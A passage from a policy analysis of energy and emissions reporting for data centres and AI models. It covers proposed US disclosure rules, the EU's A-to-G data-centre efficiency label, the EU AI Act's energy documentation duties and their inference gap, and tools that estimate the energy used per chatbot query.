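Other proposals would give the public more detail than EIA's survey. congress.wiki's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025* summarises a bill by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse that would cover data centres and mining sites with more than 100 kW of computing equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would work with EIA to collect electricity and emissions data, publish figures for each facility and charge each one fees based on how polluting its electricity is. The bill has made no progress since Whitehouse introduced it in April 2025.

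Senate bill S. 3852 would require existing data centres to report their estimated use of utilities for the current year and the next five, and new ones to do so for their first year and the five after that, according to Congress Docket's summary. The reports would be public and would help local planners, but a company's forecast of its own growth is much weaker evidence than a meter reading, and the company may have reasons to exaggerate it.

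| Measure | Who reports | What | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Data centres of 1 MW or more | Energy use and site characteristics | EIA | Totals only |
| Change to Form 861 (law) | Utilities | Electricity sold to data centres | EIA | Existing sales data are public for each utility |
| Clean Cloud Act (bill) | Data centres and mining sites above 100 kW, and utilities | Electricity and emissions | EPA, with EIA | Figures for each facility |
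| S. 3852 (bill) | New and existing data centres | Estimated utility use, up to five years ahead | A federal department | The reports |

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 would require only AI data centres above 50 MW to report to the EPA every year. This could provide AI-specific figures that a general survey can't, but the bill needs a workable definition of an AI data centre. A cloud company with accelerators in half of a building's halls could reasonably argue that the building does or doesn't qualify.

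The 50 MW threshold would also exempt some large sites. One that draws 49 MW around the clock uses about 430 million kWh a year, as much as 40,000 American homes. A developer could stay below the threshold by dividing a campus into several legal units, unless the law counts buildings with shared power and cooling as one site.

States can set their own requirements without Congress, and California included reporting rules in the data-centre laws it passed in September 2026. State rules are a poor substitute for a national count, though, because companies can move computing between states and states may differ in what they count.

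### Who should see the figures

EIA would publish the survey's results only as totals, under a 2018 law that protects answers given to federal statistical agencies. Officials may use the answers only for statistics, and anyone who deliberately reveals them can go to prison. Operators have commercial and security reasons to want this protection.

The commercial concern is that a site's electricity use reveals its computing capacity. A data centre that uses 500 million kWh a year draws 57 MW on average. If it contains H100 chips, and each accounts for 1,050 watts including the server and building, as Epoch AI assumed, it has about 54,000 of them. From the next year's figure, a competitor could tell how fast the company was expanding. A competitor that already knew the number of chips could tell how busy they were, and therefore how well the company's services were selling.

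This argument is weaker for the largest sites, because the IEA follows the construction of AI data centres by satellite and developers often announce a site's capacity to attract investors. Publishing yearly consumption would still reveal how heavily a company uses its machines, but no large operator would be at a particular disadvantage if all of them had to publish it.

The security concern is that a public file of locations, power supplies and cooling systems could help someone plan an attack. This applies much more to engineering details than to total yearly electricity use, so a regulator could publish a site's annual kWh and keep the layout of its power supply secret.

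Individual sites matter to ratepayers, who may end up paying for power lines and generators built for one customer. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a pledge to provide or pay for the generation their data centres need. Warren and Hawley wanted EIA to make reporting compulsory, partly to check that companies keep this promise. The survey as proposed can't do that, because a national total would not show which company's demand had grown, and the confidentiality law bars EIA from passing a company's answers to a regulator to enforce a commitment.

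Secrecy hinders local grid planners less, because a utility knows how much energy its own customers use. Regional planners and state officials depend more on information from others. Researchers would be able to correct national models but not to study why one site uses twice as much energy as another for similar work.

Even if EIA published only state totals, it might also have to withhold some of them, because a total can reveal roughly how much one company uses. Suppose three operators in a state use 6, 3 and 1 TWh. If EIA published the total of 10 TWh, the second operator could subtract its own 3 and conclude that the largest uses at most 7, close to the actual 6. Statistical agencies therefore withhold totals that one or two companies dominate. They often have to withhold a second state's total as well, since readers could otherwise work out the missing one by subtracting the rest from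 the national figure. EIA could probably publish a total for Virginia, which has many operators, but might have to withhold the total for a rural state with one enormous new AI campus, where residents may have the most to gain from knowing it.

EIA could partly address this by publishing totals for groups of states or for sites of similar size. It already releases anonymised records of individual buildings from its survey of commercial buildings, which lets researchers study differences between them. Anonymised records would work for a 5 MW data centre that resembles hundreds of others. But a one-gigawatt campus would be easy to identify even without its name, so EIA would have to make its figures less precise or leave out the largest sites, which matter most for AI.

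## The European Union's efficiency label for data centres

The European Union plans to publish a rating for each large data centre, whereas the proposed American survey would publish only totals. Since 2024, operators have had to report every site's energy and water use to a European database. From 2027, the database is due to generate labels from these reports, graded from A to G like those on refrigerators.

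### The European database

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW, half the American threshold. Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. They file a separate report for each site, even if they run several in one country.

Operators measure total energy where it enters the data centre and include fuel and backup generators. The total therefore covers electricity that a site generates for itself, which American utilities' sales figures omit. Operators measure the computing equipment's energy at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that keep servers running during a power cut.

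The Commission and national governments can use each site's figures for planning but must keep them confidential. The public gets only national and EU-wide figures.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) analyses the first round of reports, which operators filed in 2024 about the previous year. A weighted average of 87% of the reported energy across the EU was renewable, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. This share includes guarantees of origin, which are certificates that renewable power producers can sell separately from their electricity, so like a market-based emissions figure, it partly reflects what operators bought rather than which power stations supplied them.

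In the first round, operators with technical difficulties could also leave out total energy or the energy of the computing equipment, and calculating PUE requires both. For two rounds, colocation companies that could not collect enough data for some indicators only had to estimate how much of their computer-room floor area the figures covered.

In *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, Mereu (2026) writes that about 770 data centres must report and cites a Commission official who said that only half did so this year. If less efficient sites are also less likely to report, the EU's averages make data centres look more efficient than they are.

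### What the label grades

The European Commission published the adopted scheme, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to scrutinise it before it could enter into force. The timetable for the labels depends on neither having objected.

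The law firm Linklaters describes the July draft in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). The database would generate the first labels by 15 August 2027, and each would be valid for a year. The labels would use data from 2026, so some of it would be more than two and a half years old when the labels expired.

The label has two grades, one for PUE and one for water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water a site takes in for each kWh its computing equipment uses. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, set the limits below. The July draft kept them, though the Commission could still have changed them before adoption.

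| Grade | PUE | WUE (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | above 0.8, up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

In the drafts, the label also shows where the site's energy comes from, whether the site helps to stabilise the grid and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. None of these affects either grade in the drafts, although Mereu writes that the grade depends on all of them.

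The waste-heat entry on the label in the March draft is weak because it shows only whether a site is ready to supply heat, not whether it supplies any. Stan (2026), in *EU tells Big Tech*, reports that the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, wants technology companies to recycle their waste heat. The Commission estimates that reusing about half of the heat from European data centres would equal the heating demand of 4 million households.

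The label in that draft shows the site's name, operator, region and size category, but not its electricity use in kWh. Readers therefore can't add up a company's labels to get its total use or see whether a site's consumption has grown.

### When a more efficient data centre gets a lower grade

PUE doesn't reflect how much useful work the computing equipment does, so a large saving in electricity can lower the grade.

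Suppose the servers in a data centre draw 10 MW, and cooling and other overhead draw 2 MW. The PUE is 1.2, which gives a grade of B. The operator then replaces the servers with ones that do the same work using 5 MW. Overhead falls only to 1.5 MW, because some of it does not depend on the servers' power draw. The PUE rises to 1.3 and the grade drops to C.

| | Old servers | New servers | New servers, some old ones left on |
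|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 10 MW | 5 MW | 7 MW |
| Overhead | 2 MW | 1.5 MW | 1.7 MW |
| Total | 12 MW | 6.5 MW | 8.7 MW |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.24 |
| Grade | B | C | B |

The new servers cut the site's electricity use by 46%, from 105 to 57 million kWh a year. As the last column shows, the operator could regain its B rating by leaving 2 MW of old servers switched on but idle, which would waste about 19 million kWh a year.

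Uptime Intelligence, the Uptime Institute's research service, expected operators to find the label broadly acceptable but objected that it does not address the efficiency of computing equipment (*Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues*, 2026). This omission matters at the invented site, where the PUE is 1.2, because removing all the overhead would save only 17% of the electricity, much less than the new servers save.

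DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) quotes the Commission's defence that its indicators add no burden because they use data that operators already report. Grading computing efficiency is also difficult in practice, because no single unit of work suits both a site that stores backups and one that runs language models, and a colocation company doesn't choose its tenants' servers.

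These are good reasons to start with PUE, but the March draft calls the result an "energy efficiency class", which a buyer could reasonably take to cover the whole data centre. The Commission has to review the scheme by the end of 2028 and, according to Linklaters, must consider adding indicators for computing equipment and requiring outside audits of some of the data.

Where operators measure electricity also affects the grade. The July draft moves the measurement of computing equipment to the server racks. This should usually make PUE values worse, although Linklaters expects it to improve them. Some electricity is lost between the power supplies and the racks, and measuring at the racks counts that loss as overhead. If a site uses 12.4 MW in total and its power supplies deliver 10 MW, its PUE is 1.24, a B. If only 9.7 MW of that reaches the racks, the same site's PUE becomes 1.28, a C.

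### Nuclear power and green certificates

The March draft listed only the share of renewable energy, so a data centre that ran entirely on nuclear power would have shown 0%, the same as one that ran on coal. Giordano and Pollet (2026) reported in *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* that the Commission had planned to present the label on 3 June but postponed it amid a dispute over nuclear power.

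The July draft added a low-emission energy factor, which counts nuclear power alongside renewables, and kept the nuclear figures separate. This seems fair, since buyers who care only about emissions can use the combined figure and those who want renewable power can still see its share.

*EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the Commission invented the factor outside international standards and that the factor excludes geothermal energy, clean hydrogen and battery discharge. The complaint about batteries is weak because a battery only stores electricity, and whether its output is clean depends on how it was charged.

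The energy-source figures don't affect the grades, so a site that runs on gas can get an A for energy if its overhead is low enough. The figures could still matter commercially, because Linklaters expects public buyers and lenders to use the label.

The Commission also loosened the rules for guarantees of origin between the two drafts. In March, it wanted certificates to match a site's consumption in 15-minute periods, where certificates that detailed were available, and to come from the same electricity price zone. The July draft's basic indicator does not require time-matching and accepts certificates from connected zones. The label has a separate, stricter indicator for new generating capacity.

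Suppose a data centre uses 100 million kWh a year and buys certificates for the same amount of solar power, but the solar farms produced only 40 million kWh at times when the site could have used it. The certificates cover 100% of its consumption under the basic indicator, but only 40% under the stricter one, which matches production to consumption by time. Mereu reports the criticism that a site supplied by coal or gas at night could therefore appear to run on green power. That criticism is valid for the basic indicator, so the stricter one is a better guide for buyers.

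### Climate and water

Cooling a data centre takes more energy in a hot place than in a cold one, so CCIA argues that applying the same limits in Finland and southern Spain makes comparisons unfair. The label in the March draft shows cooling degree days (a measure of how much hot weather a place has), and a standard document explains how climate affects PUE, but neither changes the grade.

The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) describes one aim of the scheme as making it easier to compare data centres in the same region, where the climate is similar. Whether a grade that isn't adjusted for climate is fair also depends on its use. A company deciding where to put its servers should see the advantage of a cold climate, because the energy saving is real. Someone judging how well an operator has designed its cooling should allow for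 the weather, since a Spanish site graded C may be better engineered than a Finnish site graded B.

Improving one grade can also worsen the other. Cooling a building by evaporating water uses less electricity but more water, so it improves PUE and worsens WUE. A European site with Google's 2024 water use of 1.15 litres per kWh and a PUE of 1.1 would get an A for energy and a G for water.

CCIA complains that operators who improve their water grade may have to use more energy and emit more carbon. This is a real drawback, but separate grades make the trade-off visible, whereas a combined score could hide it. The fixed limits are harder to defend for water than for energy, because a litre matters much more in a dry region than in a wet one.

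### Choosing an AI service

Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the Commission's studies, expects the label to help customers choose data centres that meet their requirements, according to the institute's *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance and sustainability* (2025). This is most plausible for companies that rent space for their own servers, because the servers do the same work in any building and a lower PUE means less electricity is used overall.

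The label is much less useful to customers of an AI service, who usually don't know which data centre handles their requests. Even if they did, the grade could mislead them. Suppose one company's servers use 1 Wh per answer in a building with a PUE of 1.1, while another's use 0.3 Wh in a building with a PUE of 1.45:

*A-rated building: 1 Wh × 1.1 = 1.1 Wh per answer*

*D-rated building: 0.3 Wh × 1.45 = 0.44 Wh per answer*

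The service in the D-rated building uses less than half as much energy. Raising PUE from 1.1 to 1.9, almost the whole range of the scale, multiplies the energy per answer by only 1.7, while the energy use of open models can differ by a factor of 300 on some tasks.

The label is slightly more useful to an organisation that accounts for its own AI use. If a company knows that its model runs in a B-rated building, it can replace Watershed's default PUE of 1.56 with a value between 1.15 and 1.25, which lowers its electricity estimate by 20 to 26%. The company still needs the energy per token, which would have to come from the provider or from a separate label for AI models.

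### The planned minimum standards

The label does not require any data centre to become more efficient. The Commission is preparing a law on minimum performance standards that would set binding limits. The public consultation runs until 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans to publish a proposal in the second quarter of 2027. The supporting study began in early 2026 and lasts 24 months, so the proposal would come out before the study ends.

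Mereu lists possible requirements, including a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030 and below 1.3 for the design of new ones. These limits could change, since the Commission has not yet made its proposal. Mereu also expects the standards to become binding in the second quarter of 2027, but that is when the proposal is due, and Parliament and the Council would still have to pass it.

If these limits became law, the limit for existing sites would affect only those graded E, F or G. The limit for new sites would prohibit a building with a PUE of 1.3 designed for the hypothetical 5 MW of efficient servers, but allow one designed for the 10 MW of old servers, which uses nearly twice as much electricity for the same work.

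Mereu also lists a requirement for 100% renewable energy by 2030. Since the reported average is already 87%, many operators could meet the requirement by buying a few more certificates, if the law accepts annual certificates.

The industry group DIGITALEUROPE considers it too early to set standards. In its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), it warns of market distortions and asks for a phased approach that accounts for the links between water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse. The Commission answers that the problems could become harder to solve as consumption grows, as quoted in Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand*.

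DIGITALEUROPE is right that the evidence is limited, but that is partly because half the sites did not report this year. Waiting for complete data would reward operators for withholding it. The Commission could enforce the reporting rules first and use the 2027 reports to set the limits.

Even well-chosen PUE limits would not stop electricity use from rising. Mereu gives the EU's data-centre consumption as 68 TWh in 2024 and a projected 114 TWh in 2030, an increase of 68%. If the average PUE fell from 1.4 to 1.2, the same computing would take 14% less electricity.

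## The EU AI Act: documenting the energy use of models

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers to document how much energy their models use. It covers the models that run in data centres, not the buildings. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov et al., 2026) compared eleven jurisdictions and found no binding rule of this kind outside the EU.

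### What developers have to document

Article 53 requires companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The Act calls these companies providers. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The duty does not apply to businesses that only use another company's model, as the law firm White & Case notes in *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*.

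The Act doesn't specify how to convert computing into energy, so honest estimates can differ widely. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold the Act uses for models with "systemic risk". H100 chips would need about 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% of their top speed, or 9.4 million at 30%. The power per chip, including its share of the server and building, could be 1,050 or 1,500 watts:

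*5.6 million hours × 1.05 kW = 5.9 GWh*

*9.4 million hours × 1.5 kW = 14 GWh*

A developer that logged its chip-hours could narrow this range considerably, but it would still have to decide whether to count experiments and failed runs. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5%.

The public can't see the documentation, so buyers can't use it to compare models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand the documentation without notice but has to keep it confidential.

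The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Models released before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply.

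### Whether the duty covers inference

The Act's energy provisions don't mention inference. The phrase "energy consumption of the model" could include the energy used to run it, especially since the previous item in the annex refers to training and this one doesn't. But both items come under a paragraph about the "process for development", which Ebert and colleagues consider a weak basis for demanding inference data. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026), a notice from a regulatory news service, describes the duty more broadly, as covering both training and operations.

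The narrower reading seems more likely to survive a legal challenge, because the paragraph's opening words apply to everything listed under them. The best argument for the broader reading is that providers must keep the documentation up to date, so they could add figures for inference once people are using the model.

The wording is vague partly because energy use was hard to measure. Irina Orssich, who led the Commission's work on AI policy, said that energy came up during negotiations on the Act but that "it was hardly possible to measure it" (Euronews, 2024).

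### The Code of Practice and its exemption

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by using a voluntary Code of Practice, drawn up in 2025 with the help of industry, civil society and academia. Most major AI companies have signed it. The Code includes a Model Documentation Form with entries for the energy used in training and for inference.

Ebert and colleagues describe the inference entry as an amount of computing, while the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) describes it as energy. The same amount of computing can use different amounts of energy, depending on how close the chips come to their top speed.

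The Code also allows providers to leave out energy figures if they lack "critical information from compute or hardware provider", as the foundation quotes it. A developer that rents its machines may have no power measurements, but it normally knows which chips it rented and for how long, which is enough for a rough estimate. Many developers could therefore use the exemption if "critical" information means measured power, but few could if it means only what is needed to make a rough estimate.

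Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the Act through the legislature, called the exemption a loophole in July 2025 and asked the Commission to fix it when it assessed the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). In October he complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, arguing that the exemption violates the binding text and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

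The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. This position has some merit. Companies voluntarily signed a particular text and could withdraw if the Commission rewrote it. The Code also cannot cancel a legal duty, so a provider that leaves the energy entry blank still has to satisfy Article 53.

Lagodinsky nevertheless has the better argument about the exemption itself. The Act lets providers who lack energy data estimate energy use from computing resources, so missing data alone shouldn't excuse them from giving a figure. The Commission could tell providers that it expects an estimate without changing the Code.

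He also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. That would make the rules more uniform, but it would also give the exemption more legal weight unless the Commission dealt with the exemption first.

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to address the energy requirements and explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). In October 2026 she closed the case and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Her decisions are not binding, so closing the case did not change the Code.

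### The Commission's study and a possible label

The Commission has also ordered a study on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. From 10 April to 15 May 2026 it consulted developers, companies that deploy AI and their suppliers about which data they could provide for training and for inference. Jones (2026), in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, lists the data in question:

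- the number and precision of arithmetic operations, power draw and load
- electricity use, measured by software or by meters
- the model and configuration of the hardware, its location and the data centre's overhead
- measurement methods, assumptions and the source of the electricity

An analyst could use these data to trace most of the differences between per-task figures to their causes. The list does not include the number of requests, which an analyst would need to calculate energy per task from a service's total energy use. The AI Office promised to publish an aggregated summary of the answers, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

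The study is also meant to help design a possible energy and emissions label for AI, which, unlike the data-centre label, would apply to models or systems. But MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the AI Act. The Act's energy documentation goes to authorities, whereas a label would require companies to show customers a rating.

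A voluntary label would avoid this problem, but companies with inefficient models would have little reason to use it. Ebert and colleagues instead propose adding an energy score for AI services to the Consumer Rights Directive, which already provides for a reparability score on consumer products.

### Standards that could supply a method

Article 40(2) of the Act requires the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies for methods of saving energy and other resources. The dispute over inference also arises here. As quoted by SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, the article covers high-risk systems throughout their "lifecycle" but only the "energy-efficient development" of general-purpose models. A standard that followed this wording could therefore leave out inference, which accounts for most of the energy that a popular chatbot uses.

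The Commission sent the standards bodies a request in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act. The standards bodies have not yet delivered the energy standards, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, so providers still have no detailed requirements to follow. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these bodies develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's first progress report on energy standards is due in August 2028 and may recommend binding measures.

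The Act also empowers the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that set methods for measuring energy consumption. This could make providers' estimates comparable without revising the Act, though the figures would remain confidential.

One existing candidate is the Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) for AI, which extends an international standard for software:

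*SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R*

E is the energy used in kWh, including energy used by machines that are reserved but idle. I is the local grid's emissions per kWh. M is the software's share of the emissions from making the hardware, based on how much of the hardware's time and capacity the software uses. R is the number of functional units.

For example, suppose a machine uses 230 kWh a day and processes 200 million tokens. Making it emitted 1,300 kg of CO2e, and it lasts four years, so one day's share is 0.9 kg. The foundation gives grid emissions of about 350 grams per kWh for Germany and 20 for Sweden:

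*Germany: (230 × 0.35 + 0.9) kg ÷ 200 million tokens = 0.41 g per 1,000 tokens*

*Sweden: (230 × 0.02 + 0.9) kg ÷ 200 million tokens = 0.03 g per 1,000 tokens*

The score is about fifteen times lower in Sweden, although the machine uses the same 1.15 Wh per 1,000 tokens in both countries. SCI is therefore a reasonable measure of climate impact but a poor measure of efficiency unless companies publish E ÷ R as well. Companies cannot lower their SCI scores with carbon offsets.

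The consumer score covers the servers that run the model and supporting systems such as storage, monitoring, connections to tools and the user interface. The provider score runs from planning and data collection through training and testing to the model's retirement. Each has its own functional units:

| Score | Use | Functional unit |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Language model | One token |
| Consumer | Image generation | One image |
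| Consumer | Video generation | One second of video |
| Consumer | Agent | One run of a workflow |
| Provider | Development, including training | One arithmetic operation, training token or parameter |

Some of these units would not make systems comparable. A "workflow" can be almost any size, as Couch's and Hausfather's coding sessions show. The provider score is a bigger problem because companies can choose among three units. If two models took the same energy to develop but one has twice as many parameters, its score per parameter is half as high, even if it works no better and takes more energy to run.

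The foundation is promoting its own standard, but it acknowledges that manufacturers rarely publish data on hardware emissions, that nobody has to verify the scores, and that the units for AI may still change. It also acknowledges that reporting energy alone, as the Act requires, is simpler and easier to check.

### What a rule on inference would have to fix

Ebert and colleagues propose amending Article 53 and its annexes to require providers to publish their models' energy and water use during inference. They also want providers to name the regions where computing takes place and whether it runs on grid power or on-site generators. Such a rule would need to settle several details to produce comparable figures.

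A product's average energy use per query depends as much on how people use it as on how efficient it is. Comparing products therefore requires measuring their energy use on the same tasks, such as a short answer, a question about a long document, a hard mathematics problem and a coding job. The rule should also require providers to record whether the answers are correct, because otherwise they could save energy by giving worse ones.

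**Serving conditions.** Ebert and colleagues want independent tests and suggest building on the AI Energy Score. But its score would be a poor guide to the energy use of a busy service such as Gemini. A better test would send the tasks to the live service and calculate their energy from the machines' metered use over the same week. The regulator should keep some tasks secret, because a provider that recognised a test could send it to a smaller model.

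Providers can't directly measure the energy used by a single request, so the rule would also have to specify how to divide a machine's energy among its tokens. Suppose an agent's request rereads 100,000 cached tokens and writes 500. If a cached token counts as 5% of an output token, as Llopis-Garcia assumes, the request is equivalent to 5,500 output tokens. At 1%, the total is 1,500. Without a common weight, two companies could report energy figures that differ almost fourfold for identical requests.

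Ebert and colleagues would require annual energy totals for each AI system, along with the number of queries, the share answered from a cache, and the median, mode and standard deviation of energy per query. Readers could divide the total by the number of queries to get the mean and compare it with the median.

Percentiles would be more useful than the standard deviation. If nine in ten requests use 0.3 Wh and the rest use 30 Wh, the standard deviation is 8.9 Wh, which matches neither group's energy use. The median (0.3 Wh) and the 95th percentile (30 Wh) show how much energy a request in each group uses.

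The energy figure should include the whole server, idle machines, the building's overhead and any supporting models that check or route requests. Training energy should be reported separately. The rule must also specify whether a total covers users worldwide or only those in the EU, regardless of where the machines are.

Google's median energy per prompt fell 33-fold in a year, so an annual figure could be badly out of date. Large services could report every quarter and whenever they change their default model, and smaller ones once a year. Article 53 already requires providers to keep their documentation up to date, although the foundation describes the Act's requirement as one-time documentation.

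Ebert and colleagues propose verifying the reports through audits by the AI Office and access for vetted researchers, similar to the access EU law gives them to data from large online platforms. The Commission could also compare model reports with the figures that data centres file. If a company reported 40 GWh for inference at a site that used 300 GWh, an auditor could ask what used the other 260 GWh. This comparison would work only for data centres in the EU.

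Companies may object that the figures would reveal trade secrets. Ebert and colleagues answer that too many factors affect energy use for a competitor to work out a company's hardware and software from the figures. This argument is fairly convincing for energy per task, but not for the number of queries, which directly reveals how much customers use a service. Regulators could publish the energy figures and give exact query counts only to auditors, though outsiders would then have to rely on the provider's stated mean.

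### Who would report

A developer can't measure the energy of its model on machines it doesn't control. The duty to report should therefore fall on whoever runs the model, with help from whoever knows what the requests were for:

| Where the model runs | Who can measure the energy | Who can count the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Developer | Developer |
| A cloud company's service | Cloud company | Cloud company and its customers |
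| A hosting service for open-weight models | Hosting company | Hosting company and its customers |
| A user's own machine | User | User |

Energy use is hardest to document for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Act reduces the documentation duties for open-source models that don't pose systemic risk. Developers of open-weight models could still report training energy and a result from a standard test, while companies that host the models could report the energy use they measure. Ebert and colleagues would require cloud companies and hosting platforms to display energy scores for the models they offer, but a standard score would not show how efficiently each host runs them. Requiring reports from people who run models on their own machines would be impractical, and a regulator could also exempt small hosts.

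Calculating the energy use of a product built on another company's model requires figures from both companies. Suppose a coding tool makes twelve calls to a model for each job, at 3 Wh per call, and uses another 4 Wh on its own servers. The model's host knows the energy used per call but may not know which calls belong to the same job. The toolmaker can count the calls but needs the host's energy figure to report 40 Wh per job. For national or annual totals, the host should report the 36 Wh and the toolmaker only its own 4 Wh, or the same electricity would count twice.

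## Showing energy use to the people who use AI

The AI Act's required documentation goes to regulators, so it gives users no energy figures. Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) note in *From Perception to Action* that ChatGPT and Claude let people switch between models without showing how much energy each one uses. No other large commercial assistant appears to show this either. Most existing energy displays come from researchers, non-profit groups and companies that host open models.

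### Where the displayed numbers come from

EcoLogits is a free tool that estimates the energy, carbon and materials behind a request to a chatbot. Its developers use open models, whose energy use they can measure, and find that energy per token rises linearly with the number of parameters. Co-founder Caroline Jean-Pierre explained to Lucks (2025), in *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*, that they apply this relationship to closed models, whose size they estimate from leaks and development costs. Rincé and Banse (2025), in *EcoLogits*, call such estimates "educated guesses". If they guess 200 billion parameters and the true number is 100 billion, the energy figure will be almost twice what it should be.

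An early version of the calculator from GenAI Impact, the French non-profit behind EcoLogits, put one request at 4.39 Wh and compared it with walking 80.6 metres. Both figures are too precise for an estimate based on a guessed model size. In July 2025 the developers added minimum and maximum values. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of EcoLogits* mentions confidence intervals from a linear regression. These account for the scatter of the open models around the regression line, but not for a wrong guess about a closed model's size, unless the developers vary that too.

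The French government's gateway to language models also uses EcoLogits. According to Etalab's *Environmental footprint*, the calculation is based on the model's size, the number of output tokens, the response time and the local electricity mix. Input tokens are not listed, although the response time may partly reflect the work of reading them. The method could therefore miss much of the energy used by a coding agent, which mostly rereads text.

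Haverford College's *Methodology* describes a browser extension that applies the EcoLogits method to ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Because the extension and EcoLogits use the same method, similar figures from the two are not independent confirmation.

The TokWatt calculator adds up a day of AI use from published estimates, most of them modelled, and shows a range. Bahi's default day has twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, one question about a long document, two images and one job for a coding agent. The day's total is 176 Wh, with a range of 70 to 444 Wh. The coding agent's job makes up 85% of the total, and its estimate comes from one person's logs. The low end of the range adds up all the low values and the high end all the high ones, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle if the errors are independent.

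A company that hosts open models could show metered figures, because it can read the power draw of its own chips. Hugging Face has built a chat interface with an energy display. But a metered figure for one answer would depend on how the host divides a chip's energy among the requests that share it.

In *GPTFootprint*, Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a browser extension that adds a flat 2.9 Wh for every ChatGPT query and shows no range. That figure was de Vries's maximum for 2023. They chose an average so that the extension would not have to read users' messages. As a result, it shows 58 Wh for twenty short questions instead of about 7, and far too little when someone pastes in a whole book.

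### Everyday equivalents

Few people know how much energy a watt-hour is, so companies compare AI's energy use with that of familiar devices. Altman compared 0.34 Wh with running an efficient light bulb for a couple of minutes, and Google compared its median prompt, at 0.24 Wh, with watching television for nine seconds. Both comparisons are accurate. A 10-watt bulb uses 0.33 Wh in two minutes, and a 96-watt television uses 0.24 Wh in nine seconds.

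These comparisons are useful to someone who wonders whether one short question uses a lot of energy. They mislead when people multiply them to cover many questions, because a median leaves out heavy requests and hidden model calls. Garland and Heneghan make this criticism of a Washington Post article by Dunn and Zhao, which equates a median query with one second of microwave use and 100 questions with heating a burrito.

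To test the burrito as a unit, the table converts figures from earlier sections into burritos at 30 Wh each. The first three rows use Garland and Heneghan's model, and the last uses Hausfather's estimate for his own coding agents.

| 100 questions | Energy per question | Total | Burritos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the median | 0.30 Wh | 30 Wh | 1 |
| A university's mix of requests | 0.80 Wh | 80 Wh | 2.7 |
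| Deep problem solving | 5.46 Wh | 546 Wh | 18 |
| Prompts to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 15,000 Wh | 500 |

The burrito is a fair comparison for 100 short questions, but it could be wrong by a factor of 500 for a programmer.

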